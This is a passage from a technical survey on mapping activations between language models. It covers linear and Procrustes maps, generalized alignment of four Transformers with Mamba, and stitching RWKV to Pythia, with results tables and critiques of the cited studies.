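A linear map between two 2,048-dimensional spaces has about 4.2 million weights. With 128 training examples, the source vectors span at most 128 dimensions, which leaves at least 1,920 dimensions orthogonal to all of them (1,921 if the data are centred). Changing how the map acts on those remaining dimensions doesn't change any training prediction. If XN = 0, then X(W + N) = XW, so W + N fits the training data exactly as well as W.

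Gabriel and colleagues used these numbers to fit least-squares maps between pairs of their five models, most of which have 2,048 dimensions. They acknowledge the problem.

A two-dimensional case shows what can go wrong. Suppose that the source model encodes number on its first axis (1 for plural, −1 for singular) and tense on its second (1 for past, −1 for present). The training text happens to contain only plural sentences in the past tense, at (1, 1), and singular sentences in the present tense, at (−1, −1). The receiving model has these sentences at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Any matrix with rows (a, b) and (1 − a, −1 − b) fits perfectly, whatever a and b are. The maps disagree about a plural sentence in the present tense, at (1, −1):

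| Map | Rows of W | Plural, past (in training) | Plural, present (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights | (0.5, −0.5), (0.5, −0.5) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Rotation | (0, −1), (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Reflection | (1, 0), (0, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Another perfect fit | (3, 2), (−2, −3) | (1, −1) | (5, 5) |

Even if the map is restricted to rotations and reflections, two maps fit the training text, and they send the new sentence to opposite points. Number and tense always varied together in the training text, so it contains no information about where the new sentence belongs.

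In practice, the fitting rule determines what the map does to directions missing from the training text. Ridge sends them to zero, and so does least squares in its usual minimum-norm form. With plain gradient descent, the weights for those directions keep their random starting values. Procrustes preserves lengths, so it can't send them to zero, and where they end up depends on the numerical routine that computes the decomposition.

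If the training data doesn't determine how to map some directions, an arbitrary choice does little harm as long as new text resembles the training text. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) uses Procrustes to rotate a language model's activations for claims in other languages towards those for the same claims in English. The undetermined directions carried at most 1.7% of a held-out activation, and switching to a different optimal rotation changed the AUROC of truth judgements by less than 0.001. But a researcher may want to convert a single direction, such as a steering direction, and a good score on held-out text would not reveal whether that direction lies mostly in the part that the examples never covered.

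### Why the reverse map is not the inverse

Researchers who need to convert vectors both ways often fit one map in each direction, but the two maps are generally not inverses. For example, if two one-dimensional activations each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.7, the least-squares slope is 0.7 in both directions. A value of 10 maps to 7, which maps back to 4.9. The inverse of the first map would instead have a slope of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Each regression shrinks its predictions towards the mean because one activation only partly predicts the other.

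In many dimensions, mapping a source vector to the other model and back with two least-squares maps scales its components along certain directions by the squared canonical correlations between the models. The vector comes back unchanged only if all of these correlations equal 1, meaning it is an exact linear function of the receiving model's vector. The ridge penalty shrinks the result further.

A linear map between spaces of unequal width has no full inverse. Mapping from 768 dimensions to 1,024 and back can in principle lose nothing, but mapping from 1,024 to 768 and back must lose at least 256 dimensions. Sadeghi and Becker make this point about the two ridge maps they fit between each pair of their three language models, and they use both maps because a probe and a steering direction need different conversions. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across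 Language Models With Model Stitching*, instead trained the two maps together so that each approximately undoes the other. With Procrustes and equal widths, the two maps undo each other exactly, because swapping X and Y turns UVᵀ into its transpose, VUᵀ, which is also its inverse.

### A map that fails on another kind of text

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee tested whether a map fitted on one kind of question works on another. They paired each of five larger Transformers (labelled as having 7 to 70 billion parameters) with each of four smaller ones, for 20 pairings. They took the last-token vector at 75% of each model's depth and divided it by its length. They then fitted a ridge map with an offset on 200 questions and tested it on 100 others.

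| Fitted on | Tested on | Mean R² | Range over 20 pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | 0.343 | 0.278 to 0.446 |
| TruthfulQA | GSM8K | −3.831 | −8.170 to −1.807 |
| GSM8K | GSM8K | 0.256 | 0.176 to 0.351 |
| GSM8K | TruthfulQA | −1.729 | −3.227 to −1.081 |

They take this as strong evidence that the two kinds of reasoning occupy orthogonal subspaces, and they describe the negative scores as active interference, but the scores could arise without either. A map that turned every GSM8K problem into the same vector would have an R² of −b²/σ², where b is the distance from that vector to the true GSM8K mean and σ² is the total variance of the GSM8K vectors. A score of −3.83 corresponds to b = 1.96σ, a miss of about two standard deviations. Arithmetic word problems resemble one another, which keeps σ small, so missing the mean by a given distance lowers R² more.

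Ridge regression produces errors of this kind because it sends every source direction that has no training data to zero. With 200 training questions and the 8,192 dimensions of the largest model, there are at least 7,992 such directions. To the extent that GSM8K problems differ from TruthfulQA questions in those directions, the converted vectors stay near the TruthfulQA mean.

A follow-up with more data, *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026), supports this explanation. It fitted ridge maps for all 110 ordered pairs of 11 Transformers, on nine kinds of text. Maps fitted halfway through the models on 600 prompts of one kind had a mean R² of 0.48 on new prompts of the same kind and −1.94 on the other eight. Maps fitted on TruthfulQA and tested on GSM8K again did worst, at −3.82. But a single map fitted on all nine kinds together (5,400 prompts) scored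 0.47 on average and was positive even on GSM8K. A single map could not have matched the specialised ones if different kinds of text needed incompatible maps.

The number of examples mattered too. With only 600 prompts spread over all nine kinds of text, the score fell to 0.27. Varied training text did not remove the need for relevant text, since a map fitted on eight kinds scored −0.62 on the ninth.

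Armstrong and colleagues also prove what ridge does when the true relation between the models is a linear map A plus random noise. On average, the fitted map equals A with each principal source direction multiplied by the factor s/(s + λ) from before. It is therefore almost right along directions that the training text covers well and zero along directions that the text never covers. Assuming a linear relation seems reasonable here, because a flexible nonlinear map raised R² by only about 0.05. Even the nonlinear map left nearly half the variance unexplained.

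### Final states that another model can read out

Gorbett and Jana fitted affine maps between the final states of different models and found that the converted vectors remained useful even when the training text was unrelated to the task. This seems at first to contradict the discussion above.

Their first experiments used five embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They treat all five as Transformers: commercial services from OpenAI, Google and Cohere, and two open models based on Qwen and Mistral. They trained a linear classifier on one model's vectors, froze it, and gave it converted vectors from another model. When the map was fitted on the task's own training text, accuracy usually fell only slightly. On DBpedia, where the task is to sort encyclopedia entries by type, it fell by at most 0.3 percentage points from about 99%. The largest loss was on MNLI, where the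 task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and accuracy for one pair of models dropped from 87.9% to 61.3%.

They also tried text generation with chat models of 270 million to 32 billion parameters, again all Transformers. At each step they converted the source model's final state and passed it to the receiving model's frozen readout, which picked the next token. On 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Qwen2.5-7B scored 68% through the readout of Llama-3-8B, and Llama scored 48% through Qwen's. By themselves, Qwen scored 70% and Llama 58%. The source model does nearly all the computation in this set-up, so it makes sense that a strong source gives better results.

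Open-ended answers were harder. For 11 pairs of models, two AI judges gave the text average scores of 3.9 to 4.7 out of 10, compared with 6.5 to 7.1 for most of the larger models on their own. Other pairs produced gibberish. Among 23 pairs of larger models, quality correlated at 0.90 with the share of tokens that the two tokenizers split identically. Shared tokens were not enough, however, since Mistral-Nemo and Qwen2.5-14B scored 4.13 in one direction and 1.86 in the other with the same two tokenizers.

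Gorbett and Jana conclude that this compatibility exists only in the last one or two layers, because maps between earlier layers gave 0% on MMLU. That result is weaker evidence than it seems because, as they describe the test, the converted vectors went straight to the receiving model's readout, skipping its remaining layers. The readout is not trained on middle-layer vectors, so it might have failed even on those from the receiving model itself. The follow-up by Armstrong and colleagues found a better linear fit in the middle layers (0.47) than in the last (0.34).

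### How both results can be true

The choice of layer does not explain the difference between the two studies. In the follow-up, maps between last layers also failed on other kinds of text, with a mean R² of −1.65.

Part of the mismatch between R² and accuracy comes from how they are computed. Accuracy depends only on which class or token gets the highest score. If a map adds the same error to every vector, R² may become very negative, while the ranking of the classes often stays the same. Errors in directions the classifier doesn't use lower R² but don't affect accuracy. Conversely, a small error in a direction that separates two classes can greatly reduce accuracy while barely changing R².

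The rest comes from the training text. For their main results, Gorbett and Jana fitted and tested the map on the same task, usually with thousands of examples. When they fitted it on unrelated text (Wikipedia and film reviews), accuracy fell much further. The table gives the range over three pairs of embedding models:

| Task | Receiving model's own vectors | Map fitted on unrelated text | Same, plus 128 task examples |
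|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia (type of entry) | 99.1–99.2% | 53.5–79.6% | 94.1–96.5% |
| TREC (type of question) | 95.4–96.6% | 57.6–65.6% | 81.0–87.4% |
| AG News (topic) | 92.1–93.4% | 71.4–85.9% | 88.2–89.2% |
| MNLI (does it follow?) | 62.4–77.6% | 44.5–64.0% | 48.9–72.9% |

Gorbett and Jana stress that a map fitted without any task text gave higher accuracy than a new classifier trained on 64 labelled examples of the task in 8 of the 12 combinations of task and model pair. They infer that the relation between two models' final states is largely independent of the task. But accuracy fell by 20 to 45 points on DBpedia, and most of that loss was recovered with 128 examples. Armstrong and colleagues found the same pattern with R². One linear map can serve many kinds of text if the examples used to fit it include those kinds.

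## Four Transformers and one Mamba model in a shared space

Nearly all the maps described so far connect Transformers to one another. Gabriel and colleagues included a state-space model, Mamba-1.4B, alongside four Transformers from different organisations: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Pythia-1.4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and OLMo-1B. They wrote 200 short texts, 20 in each of ten categories, such as factual statements, questions, grammatical nonsense and source code. They later wrote 200 new texts in the same categories to check whether the results would repeat. In all five models, the representations of code and non-English text were far from those of the other texts, so most of the results are based on the remaining 160 texts in each set.

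Each text's vector was the average of its token vectors at a given layer. Averaging avoids matching tokens across tokenizers, but it hides whether two models hold the same information at the same token. It may also put Mamba at a disadvantage, because Mamba's last-token vector separated the ten categories better than its average did.

### Comparing nearest neighbours without a map

For the first comparison, Gabriel and colleagues took each model separately, computed the cosine between every pair of texts using only that model's vectors, and found each text's nearest neighbour. Two models agree on a text if its nearest neighbour is the same in both. With 160 texts, two unrelated models would agree on about 1 text in 159, a rate of 0.0063.

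A permutation test checks whether the observed agreement could be luck. The researcher shuffles which vector belongs to which text in one of the models, computes the agreement again, and repeats this many times. Shuffling keeps all the distances within each model and breaks only the link between the two. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give the p-value as

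p = (1 + c) / (K + 1),

where K is the number of shuffles and c is how many of them score at least as high as the true pairing. Gabriel and colleagues used 2,000 shuffles, so the smallest possible p-value was about 0.0005, and they got it on both sets.

| Pairs of models | Agreement, set 1 | Agreement, set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Six Transformer pairs | 0.388 | 0.474 |
| Four pairs with Mamba | 0.230 | 0.306 |

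These figures are for the final layer, where the four pairs that include Mamba agreed least often of the ten pairs in both sets. Even the weakest pair, Mamba with OLMo, agreed 35 to 43 times as often as expected by chance.

Agreement between two models can be far above chance and still be low. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared the ten nearest neighbours of each item in an image model and a language model. In a pool of 15 million items, the overlap was thousands of times chance but only 0.8%. In a pool of 1,024 it was 13.5%, partly because two models can share a neighbour when the pool contains nothing closer. Agreement held up much better between models that both process text or both process images, at 35 to 62% in the large pools. A Transformer and Mamba both process text, so their agreement might hold up too, but 160 texts are too few to tell.

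The permutation test also shows only that some relation exists. Gabriel and colleagues had first compared the average vectors of whole categories, and the models' distances between categories correlated at 0.81. But when they shuffled the texts among the categories, the correlation was still 0.63 on average, and about 5% of the shuffles matched the real score. The researchers attribute the correlation between random groups to shallow features such as word length and rarity. The agreement on individual texts is better evidence, because neither length nor rarity correlated at more than 0.18 with any model's distances.

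Mamba's disadvantage depends on depth. At 75% of the way through the models, pairs that included Mamba agreed almost as often as pairs of Transformers, with a gap of 0.014 on the first set and 0.004 on the second. At the final layer, the gaps were 0.16 and 0.17. Neighbours in Pythia, SmolLM2 and OLMo change considerably on entering the last layer, and in partly similar ways, while Mamba's change little. This can't fully explain the gap, because Qwen's neighbours change even less, yet Qwen still agreed better with the other Transformers than Mamba did with any model.

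### The best fitted map involved Mamba

Gabriel and colleagues then fitted a least-squares map for each of the 20 ordered pairs of models. They fitted each map on 128 texts and tested it on the other 32, rotating through five such splits. In each test, they used the map to convert a held-out text's vector, then found the receiving model's closest vector, by cosine, among the 32 held-out texts. Retrieval accuracy is the fraction of held-out texts for which the closest vector belongs to the same text. Chance is 1/32, or 0.031.

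Final-layer accuracy ranged from 0.70 to 0.97, with a mean of 0.82 on the first set and 0.85 on the second. Mamba pairs were no longer the weakest, and the most accurate map, at 0.97, was between Mamba and SmolLM2.

Gabriel and colleagues suggest that Mamba's activations are rotated or scaled differently from the Transformers' rather than incompatible with them. Rotation cannot explain the mismatch in the first comparison, which used only cosines within each model, because rotating a model's space leaves those cosines unchanged. Stretching some coordinates more than others could explain it. Suppose one model places three texts at (1, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 1). By angle, the first text's nearest neighbour is the second. If another model multiplies the first coordinate by 3, the texts move to (3, 1), (3, 2) and (9, 1), and the first text's nearest neighbour becomes the third. The nearest neighbour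 then differs between the two models even though a linear map converts one space into the other perfectly.

A large component shared by all of a model's vectors could also distort the cosines, but centring the vectors before fitting the map removes it. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) found a mean cosine of 0.9999 between the recurrent states that Mamba-130M reached after different sentences. They got conflicting results for averaged token outputs, which are closer to what Gabriel and colleagues used, with 0.997 on benchmark sentences and 0.45 on ten unrelated ones. RoBERTa, a Transformer, had 0.98 on the same benchmark, so it's not clear that high cosines distinguish Mamba from Transformers.

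The two scores also measure different things. Neighbour agreement requires the same text, out of 159, to be nearest in both models, and a tiny shift can swap two candidates that are almost equally close. Retrieval only requires a converted vector to be closer to its own counterpart than to 31 other texts, and anything distinctive about the text can help, including its words. Retrieval through the shared space described below was 0.99 at the embedding layer, before any block had processed the text. The residual stream carries those embeddings forward, so word overlap may account for some of the success in later layers too.

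The reversal is therefore a good reason not to take Mamba's low neighbour agreement as a sign that information is missing. It is not evidence that Mamba resembles SmolLM2 more than the Transformers resemble one another, because the 0.97 comes from the best of 20 maps.

### Generalized Procrustes Analysis

Twenty separate maps have no common coordinate system, and converting from Qwen to Pythia and then to Mamba can give a different result from converting directly from Qwen to Mamba. Generalized Procrustes Analysis (GPA), which the statistician John Gower published in 1975, instead rotates all the models into one shared space. *Generalizing Procrustes Analysis for Better Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Kementchedjhieva, Ruder and colleagues, 2018) used GPA to align word vectors from different languages.

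Gabriel and colleagues first centred each model's activations and kept the 100 directions with the most variance, because Qwen has 1,536 dimensions and the other models have 2,048. Call the resulting table X_m for model m, with one row per text. GPA looks for an orthogonal matrix R_m for each of the M models, and a consensus table G, that minimise

Σ_m ‖X_m R_m − G‖².

It does so by repeating two steps:

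1. Hold G fixed and rotate each model towards it. This is an ordinary Procrustes problem with G as the target, so the singular value decomposition of X_mᵀG gives R_m directly.
2. Hold the rotations fixed and replace G with the average of the rotated tables, (1/M) Σ_m X_m R_m.

Each step minimizes the sum while holding the other step's result fixed, so the sum never increases. Gabriel and colleagues stopped when the sum changed by less than 10⁻⁸, or after 50 rounds.

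The procedure needs some starting value for G, and they used the first model's table. That model gets no special role, because step 2 immediately replaces its table with the average of all five. When G is the average, the sum also equals

(1/M) Σ_(i<j) ‖X_i R_i − X_j R_j‖²,

so GPA minimises the total mismatch over all pairs of models and counts every pair equally. It may stop at a local minimum, however, and a different starting table could then give a different answer.

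Multiplying by R_a and then by R_bᵀ converts from model a's space to model b's. Going through a third model c gives the same result, because R_cᵀR_c is the identity. Five rotations thus replace 20 separate maps between pairs of models. Kementchedjhieva and colleagues argue that the average is also an easier target than another model's space, because the average already includes the table being rotated.

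### Better at the final layer, worse in the middle

The table gives mean retrieval accuracy over the 20 ordered pairs:

| Layer | Shared space | Pairwise maps |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer, set 1 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Final layer, set 2 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 25 to 75% depth, set 1 | 0.26–0.40 | 0.56–0.67 |

At the final layer, every ordered pair of models scored between 0.77 and 0.99 through the shared space. The two lowest scores were for conversions between Qwen and Mamba on the first set, so Mamba's good results depend partly on the kind of map.

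GPA's advantage at the final layer may have little to do with the consensus. The pairwise maps were unrestricted, and 128 texts were far too few to determine them, whereas GPA could only rotate within 100 dimensions. A fairer test would compare GPA with separate rotations for each pair. Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Multi-way Representation Alignment*, using ten language models, one per language, and scored each method on finding a sentence's translation. GPA scored 0.433 and pairwise rotations 0.430. Generalized canonical correlation analysis, which can also stretch the spaces, scored 0.487.

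A rotation is too restrictive in the middle layers. The four Transformers concentrate their variance in two directions there, Mamba does not, and a rotation cannot change how variance is spread. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, by Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), offers a possible cause. In the Transformers they studied, including Pythia and Qwen2, the first token's vector grows to 1,000 to 10,000 times its usual size in the middle layers and dominates the activations. Averaging over a text's tokens would include this vector, with a weight that depends on the text's length. Gabriel and colleagues saw oversized first-token vectors in three of their Transformers but did not test whether these caused the poor middle-layer results.

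The middle layers are more informative for comparing architectures, and the pairwise maps found the right text there more than half the time on average. But that average covers 12 maps between Transformers and only 8 that involve Mamba, so it doesn't show how well Mamba's middle layers match those of the Transformers.

The study also does not establish how many dimensions the models share. Accuracy stopped improving once the shared space had 200 dimensions, but the 128 centred training texts span at most 127 dimensions, so any further ones were empty. Gabriel and colleagues first attributed the plateau to the models, then noticed this limit.

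### Mathematical notation

Gabriel and colleagues next tested the shared space on kinds of text they had left out of the fit. They used ten examples of each kind, so chance was 0.10. Commands and bare lists reached 0.90, but mathematical expressions reached only 0.30. To find out whether numbers were the problem, they tried ordinary prose full of numbers, which scored 0.81, and notation with many symbols and fewer numbers, which scored 0.24. Symbols seem to break the alignment, though ten examples of each kind are too few to locate the boundary precisely.

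This may be another case of a map failing on text that its training examples did not cover. Adding code and non-English text to those examples raised accuracy on them from 0.45 to 0.84, and lowered accuracy on the original eight categories only slightly, from 0.92 to 0.90. The researchers did not try adding mathematical notation.

Models may also agree less about such text in the first place. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (Saha, He and Khosla, 2026) applied the same alternating procedure to 12 language models, all Transformers. Retrieval among 300 new sentences ranged from 0.55 to 0.97, depending on the model. The models agreed most on predictable everyday sentences, such as ones about walking into a living room, and least on technical statements, fragments and stray web text.

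### A correctness signal that was really question category

If the shared space contained information about which model would answer a question correctly, a program could use it to send each question to that model. An initial test suggested that the space did contain this information. Gabriel and colleagues gave Pythia 48 questions and checked whether its answers to each question and to that question's nearest neighbour in the space were both right or both wrong. This was true for 90% of the questions, compared with 50% when they shuffled the results.

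But Pythia got all 24 arithmetic questions wrong and 21 of the 24 factual ones right. A space that only separated arithmetic from facts would score 100% on the arithmetic questions and, with neighbours picked at random, about 77% on the factual ones, for an average of 89%. Among the factual questions alone, the actual score was 83% (p = 0.25). On a harder set of 40 factual questions, it was 83% against 78% by chance (p = 0.29). Pythia made only three mistakes on the first factual set and five on the second, so a weak signal could have gone unnoticed.

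Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, ran a similar check on other Transformers, comparing probes on activations with classifiers given only features of the question, such as its topic and wording. On Kazei's own questions, Qwen3-1.7B's activations improved predictions of correctness by 3 percentage points or less. On two public question sets, Llama 3.2 3B's activations added 21 to 25 points, 2 to 6 times as much as Qwen's did. Some models' activations therefore do carry information about whether the model will answer correctly. Kazei read the activations at the last token before the answer, where such information may be easier to find than in an average over the whole question.

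Gabriel and colleagues built a router that used only the question's category. It identified arithmetic and factual questions with 98% accuracy, then sent all of them to Qwen, which was at least as good as every other model on both. Either Qwen or SmolLM2 came first on each of the four kinds of task they tried, so choosing a weaker model had no benefit. In one task, the models had to give the value paired with a key earlier in the prompt, which state-space models are known to do poorly. Mamba got 46% right, compared with 54% for Pythia and 100% for Qwen, although it beat Pythia on the other three tasks. Gabriel and colleagues caution against linking this weakness to Mamba's low neighbour agreement, because they did not test for a connection.

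## Joining the layers of a recurrent model and a Transformer

Retrieval accuracy measures only whether a converted vector is closer to its counterpart than to the alternatives. Stitching directly tests whether the receiving model can use that vector. The researcher runs the first layers of one frozen model, converts the activations, runs the last layers of another frozen model on the result, and measures how well the combination performs. Gorbett and Jana generated text with an extreme form of stitching, in which the second model contributed only its readout.

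### Where stitching comes from

*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced stitching for image networks. Lenc and Vedaldi attached the first layers of various networks to the last layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and trained only a linear layer in between. Without the linear layer, the combined network got more than 99% of the images wrong. With it placed after the fourth of five convolutional layers, the combined network got 46% wrong when the first layers came from a network trained on the same images as AlexNet, and 54% wrong when they came from a network trained on photographs of places. AlexNet alone got 43% wrong.

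Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned model stitching into a measure of similarity. Their stitching penalty is the stitched model's error minus the receiving model's error. Information the receiving layers don't use doesn't affect the penalty. For example, adding 1,000 random coordinates to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, but a stitching layer can discard them.

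The stitching layer has to be simple, since a powerful one could itself perform computation that the joined networks lack. To check that theirs was simple enough, Bansal and colleagues attached an untrained network to a trained one and found a large increase in error, especially at later layers. Two networks trained from different random starting points could be joined at any layer with at most about 3 percentage points of extra error. They studied only image networks and warned that stitching two different architectures "can be tricky".

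Both of these studies trained the stitching layer to do well on the task, which is called task-loss matching. Direct matching instead fits the converted activations to the receiving model's own. Chen and colleagues used direct matching to join pairs of Transformer language models from the same family. When they ran the first half of GPT-2 small and continued in GPT-2 medium, the next-token loss was 3.08. Alone, the two models had losses of 3.07 and 2.77, so the combination was about as good as the weaker one. Starting in Pythia-70M and continuing in Pythia-160M gave a loss of 3.99, which was worse than either model alone (3.60 and 3.14).

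### A recurrent model that is not Mamba

Kotama and colleagues tried the same across architectures, with RWKV-4-Raven-7B and Tulu-Pythia-6.9b. Tulu-Pythia is a Transformer. RWKV is a linear recurrent model, and its layers differ from Mamba's. According to Peng, Alcaide and colleagues (2023), in *RWKV*, each layer computes a key k_t and a value v_t from the current and previous tokens and keeps two running sums:

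a_t = e^(−w) a_(t−1) + e^(k_t) v_t
b_t = e^(−w) b_(t−1) + e^(k_t)

In RWKV, the ratio a_t / b_t is an average of past values in which older tokens count less. Gu and Dao describe this as the ratio of two SSMs. The full formula also gives the current token its own weight. RWKV's decay rate w is fixed after training, whereas Mamba's depends on the current token, so a result for RWKV may not hold for Mamba.

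The two models were also unusually easy to join, having been chosen because they share a tokenizer, depth (32 blocks) and width (4,096 dimensions). Both were trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and later on partly overlapping sets of instructions and answers.

The adapter passes only the residual stream from one model to the other. It converts the vector at each token position, and the receiving model's blocks build their own recurrent states or attention caches from the converted vectors. The experiment therefore does not directly test whether a recurrent state can be converted.

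### Two encoders, two decoders and a common space

The adapter is a small network with four parts. Encoders E_A and E_B turn the activations of RWKV (A) and Pythia (B) into vectors in a common latent space, which also has 4,096 dimensions. Decoders D_A and D_B turn latent vectors back into activations. One adapter serves all 32 layers. To make the layers comparable, it first standardizes each dimension at each layer by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and it reverses this step after decoding.

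Let x_A and x_B be the two models' standardised activations at the same token and layer. The latent vectors are

z_A = LN(E_A(x_A)),  z_B = LN(E_B(x_B)),

where LN is a layer normalisation, which gives every latent vector a mean of zero and the same length. Training minimises

‖D_A(z_A + ξ_A) − x_A‖² + ‖D_B(z_B + ξ_B) − x_B‖² + ‖z_A − z_B‖²,

where ξ_A and ξ_B are random noise and each term is an average over tokens and dimensions. The first two terms reward each decoder for recovering its own model's activations. The third pulls the two latent vectors for the same token together. No term rewards converting RWKV's activations into Pythia's. That conversion, D_B(z_A), works only to the extent that z_A is close enough to z_B for Pythia's decoder to read it.

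Without the noise, both encoders could satisfy the third term trivially by producing almost the same latent vector for every token, with tiny variations that the decoders then amplify. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 in each dimension would be much larger than these variations and make reconstruction fail. The encoders can't offset the noise by making the latent vectors longer, because the layer normalisation fixes their length.

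Kotama and colleagues trained the adapter on about 232,000 token positions from Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers. The adapter has 268.5 million parameters, or 1.9% of the two models' total.

### Why the raw correlation is too high

On new Alpaca text, the correlation between z_A and z_B over all tokens and dimensions was 0.965. Most of this came from a component that was the same for every token and so carried no information about the text. The noise had limited this component, but it still made up 65% of the latent vectors' squared length.

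Let f be the share of the squared length that varies between tokens, here 0.35. If f is equal for both models and their constant components point the same way, then

ρ_raw = (1 − f) + f ρ_centred.

The centred correlation, ρ_centred, is the correlation after subtracting each dimension's mean over tokens. It was 0.901, which gives a raw correlation of 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.901 = 0.965. If the varying parts had been unrelated, the raw correlation would still have been 0.65, so Kotama and colleagues use the centred value.

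### How much of the activations survives

A centred correlation of 0.901 between latent vectors does not mean that the decoders recover the activations equally well. The table gives R² on new Alpaca text, averaged over the 32 layers:

| | Decoded as RWKV | Decoded as Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded from RWKV | 0.695 | 0.559 |
| Encoded from Pythia | 0.590 | 0.711 |

The adapter loses a lot of information even when it returns activations to the model they came from. For Pythia, it leaves 0.289 of the variance unexplained when it starts from Pythia's own activations and 0.441 when it starts from RWKV's. Much of the error may therefore be unrelated to the difference between the architectures. The latent space is as wide as the residual stream, so a shortage of dimensions is an unlikely cause. The training noise could be a cause, but Kotama and colleagues did not train an adapter with less noise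 to test this. They also used this evaluation text to pick the best version of the adapter, which may make the results look slightly too good.

To check that the match is specific to each token, they randomly shuffled Pythia's activations while keeping RWKV's in order. The centred correlation fell from 0.901 to 0.000. R² fell from 0.561 to −0.592 for RWKV to Pythia, and from 0.592 to −0.609 in the other direction. The starting values differ slightly from those in the table because this test used less text. R² would be expected to fall this far below zero if the predictions varied as much as before but were now unrelated to their targets.

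The random re-pairing control rules out the possibility that the two sets of activations merely have similar overall distributions, but it doesn't show what the models have in common at each token. Both models have just read the same word at the same position, and even if their activations shared only that information, random re-pairing would remove the match. A stricter control would re-pair activations only between occurrences of the same word at similar positions.

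Affine maps, which are much simpler than the adapter, do nearly as well. Kotama and colleagues used ridge regression to fit a separate map for each direction at five of the layers. The average R² was 0.487 from RWKV to Pythia and 0.535 from Pythia to RWKV, compared with 0.558 and 0.576 for the adapter on the same text. The adapter's flexibility therefore does not fully explain the agreement between the models.

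### Same-numbered layers are not natural partners

The adapter learned from pairs of layers with the same number, such as block 10 of RWKV and block 10 of Pythia. This pairing is the obvious choice if both models go through the same stages at the same depth. Kotama and colleagues checked whether they do by comparing every layer of one model with every layer of the other, without the adapter.

Linear CKA between RWKV and Pythia averaged only 0.05 for same-numbered layers and 0.03 for other pairs. Only 2 of RWKV's 32 layers were most similar to the same-numbered Pythia layer, while 14 were most similar to Pythia's first layer and 12 to its last.

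Overall similarity looked very different with linear maps, which had an R² between 0.62 and 0.94 for every pair of layers, but same-numbered layers again had no clear advantage. Their average R² was 0.87, compared with 0.84 for the other pairs, and the same-numbered layer was the best match in 3 of 32 cases. These scores are too high because the researchers tested each map on the same 22,400 tokens they had fitted it on. With 4,096 input dimensions, least squares would reach an R² of about 0.18 on that many tokens even if the inputs were random.

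The correlation of 0.901 therefore measures how well the adapter worked for the layer pairs it was given. Another pairing might have worked about as well, so the result is not evidence that the two architectures process text in the same order.

### What the joined models could do

Kotama and colleagues joined the models in both directions after 5, 9, 17 or 25 blocks, always running 32 blocks in total. They tested the joined models on the multiple-choice science questions in ARC-Easy and SciQ, where guessing scores about 25%. RWKV alone scored 61.8% on ARC-Easy and 67.0% on SciQ, while Pythia alone scored 65.3% and 81.0%. The R² columns give the adapter's score at the layer where the models join.

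| Blocks run by first model | RWKV→Pythia: R² | ARC-Easy | SciQ | Pythia→RWKV: R² | ARC-Easy | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.570 | 59.6% | 70.9% | 0.552 | 62.2% | 69.2% |
| 9 | 0.555 | 59.0% | 67.7% | 0.517 | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| 17 | 0.575 | 48.6% | 54.5% | 0.604 | 57.5% | 68.0% |
| 25 | 0.567 | 47.0% | 51.1% | 0.608 | 59.6% | 69.9% |

All eight joined models did far better than guessing on both sets, and all did significantly worse than Pythia alone. Only RWKV→Pythia, joined after 5 blocks, was significantly better than RWKV alone, and only on SciQ. That advantage depends on scoring each option by its average log-probability per token. With summed log-probabilities, the joined model is 2.7 points worse than RWKV.

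The receiving layers use the converted vectors. Five blocks of Pythia followed by Pythia's readout scored 26.8% on ARC-Easy, and adding 27 blocks of RWKV raised this to 62.2%. But this model is mostly RWKV, and after five blocks the activations may still consist largely of information about individual words. Scoring close to RWKV's own 61.8% is therefore weak evidence that the models share more abstract representations. Joining the models after 17 blocks is a harder test, and the direction made a large difference. Pythia→RWKV scored 8.9 points higher than RWKV→Pythia on ARC-Easy and 13.5 points higher on SciQ.

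In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) criticises stitching for being one-directional and proposes a method that swaps activations both ways between small networks, including recurrent ones and two-layer Transformers trained to count. The gap between RWKV→Pythia and Pythia→RWKV illustrates the problem, because a researcher who had tried only one direction would have formed a quite different view of how compatible the models are.

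As a control, Kotama and colleagues also passed each model's activations through the adapter and back into the same model. When RWKV ran the first 25 blocks, accuracy on ARC-Easy was 52.2% if RWKV also ran the rest and 47.0% if Pythia did. When Pythia ran the first 25 blocks, accuracy was 59.4% if Pythia also ran the rest and 59.6% if RWKV did. At this depth, accuracy depended more on which model came first than on whether the activations crossed to another architecture. RWKV scores 61.8% without the adapter, so the adapter seems to lose something in RWKV's late activations that is needed to answer the questions.

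### Perplexity on Wikipedia text

The joined models were much worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, so lower is better, and a model that always spread its probability evenly over ten tokens, including the right one, would score 10. The table gives results for texts of 512 tokens, with the models joined after 5 blocks:

| Model | Alpaca | WikiText (Wikipedia articles) |
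|---|---|---|
| RWKV alone | 3.42 | 11.33 |
| Pythia alone | 5.19 | 16.22 |
| RWKV→Pythia | 6.40 | 93.87 |
| Pythia→RWKV | 3.85 | 45.00 |

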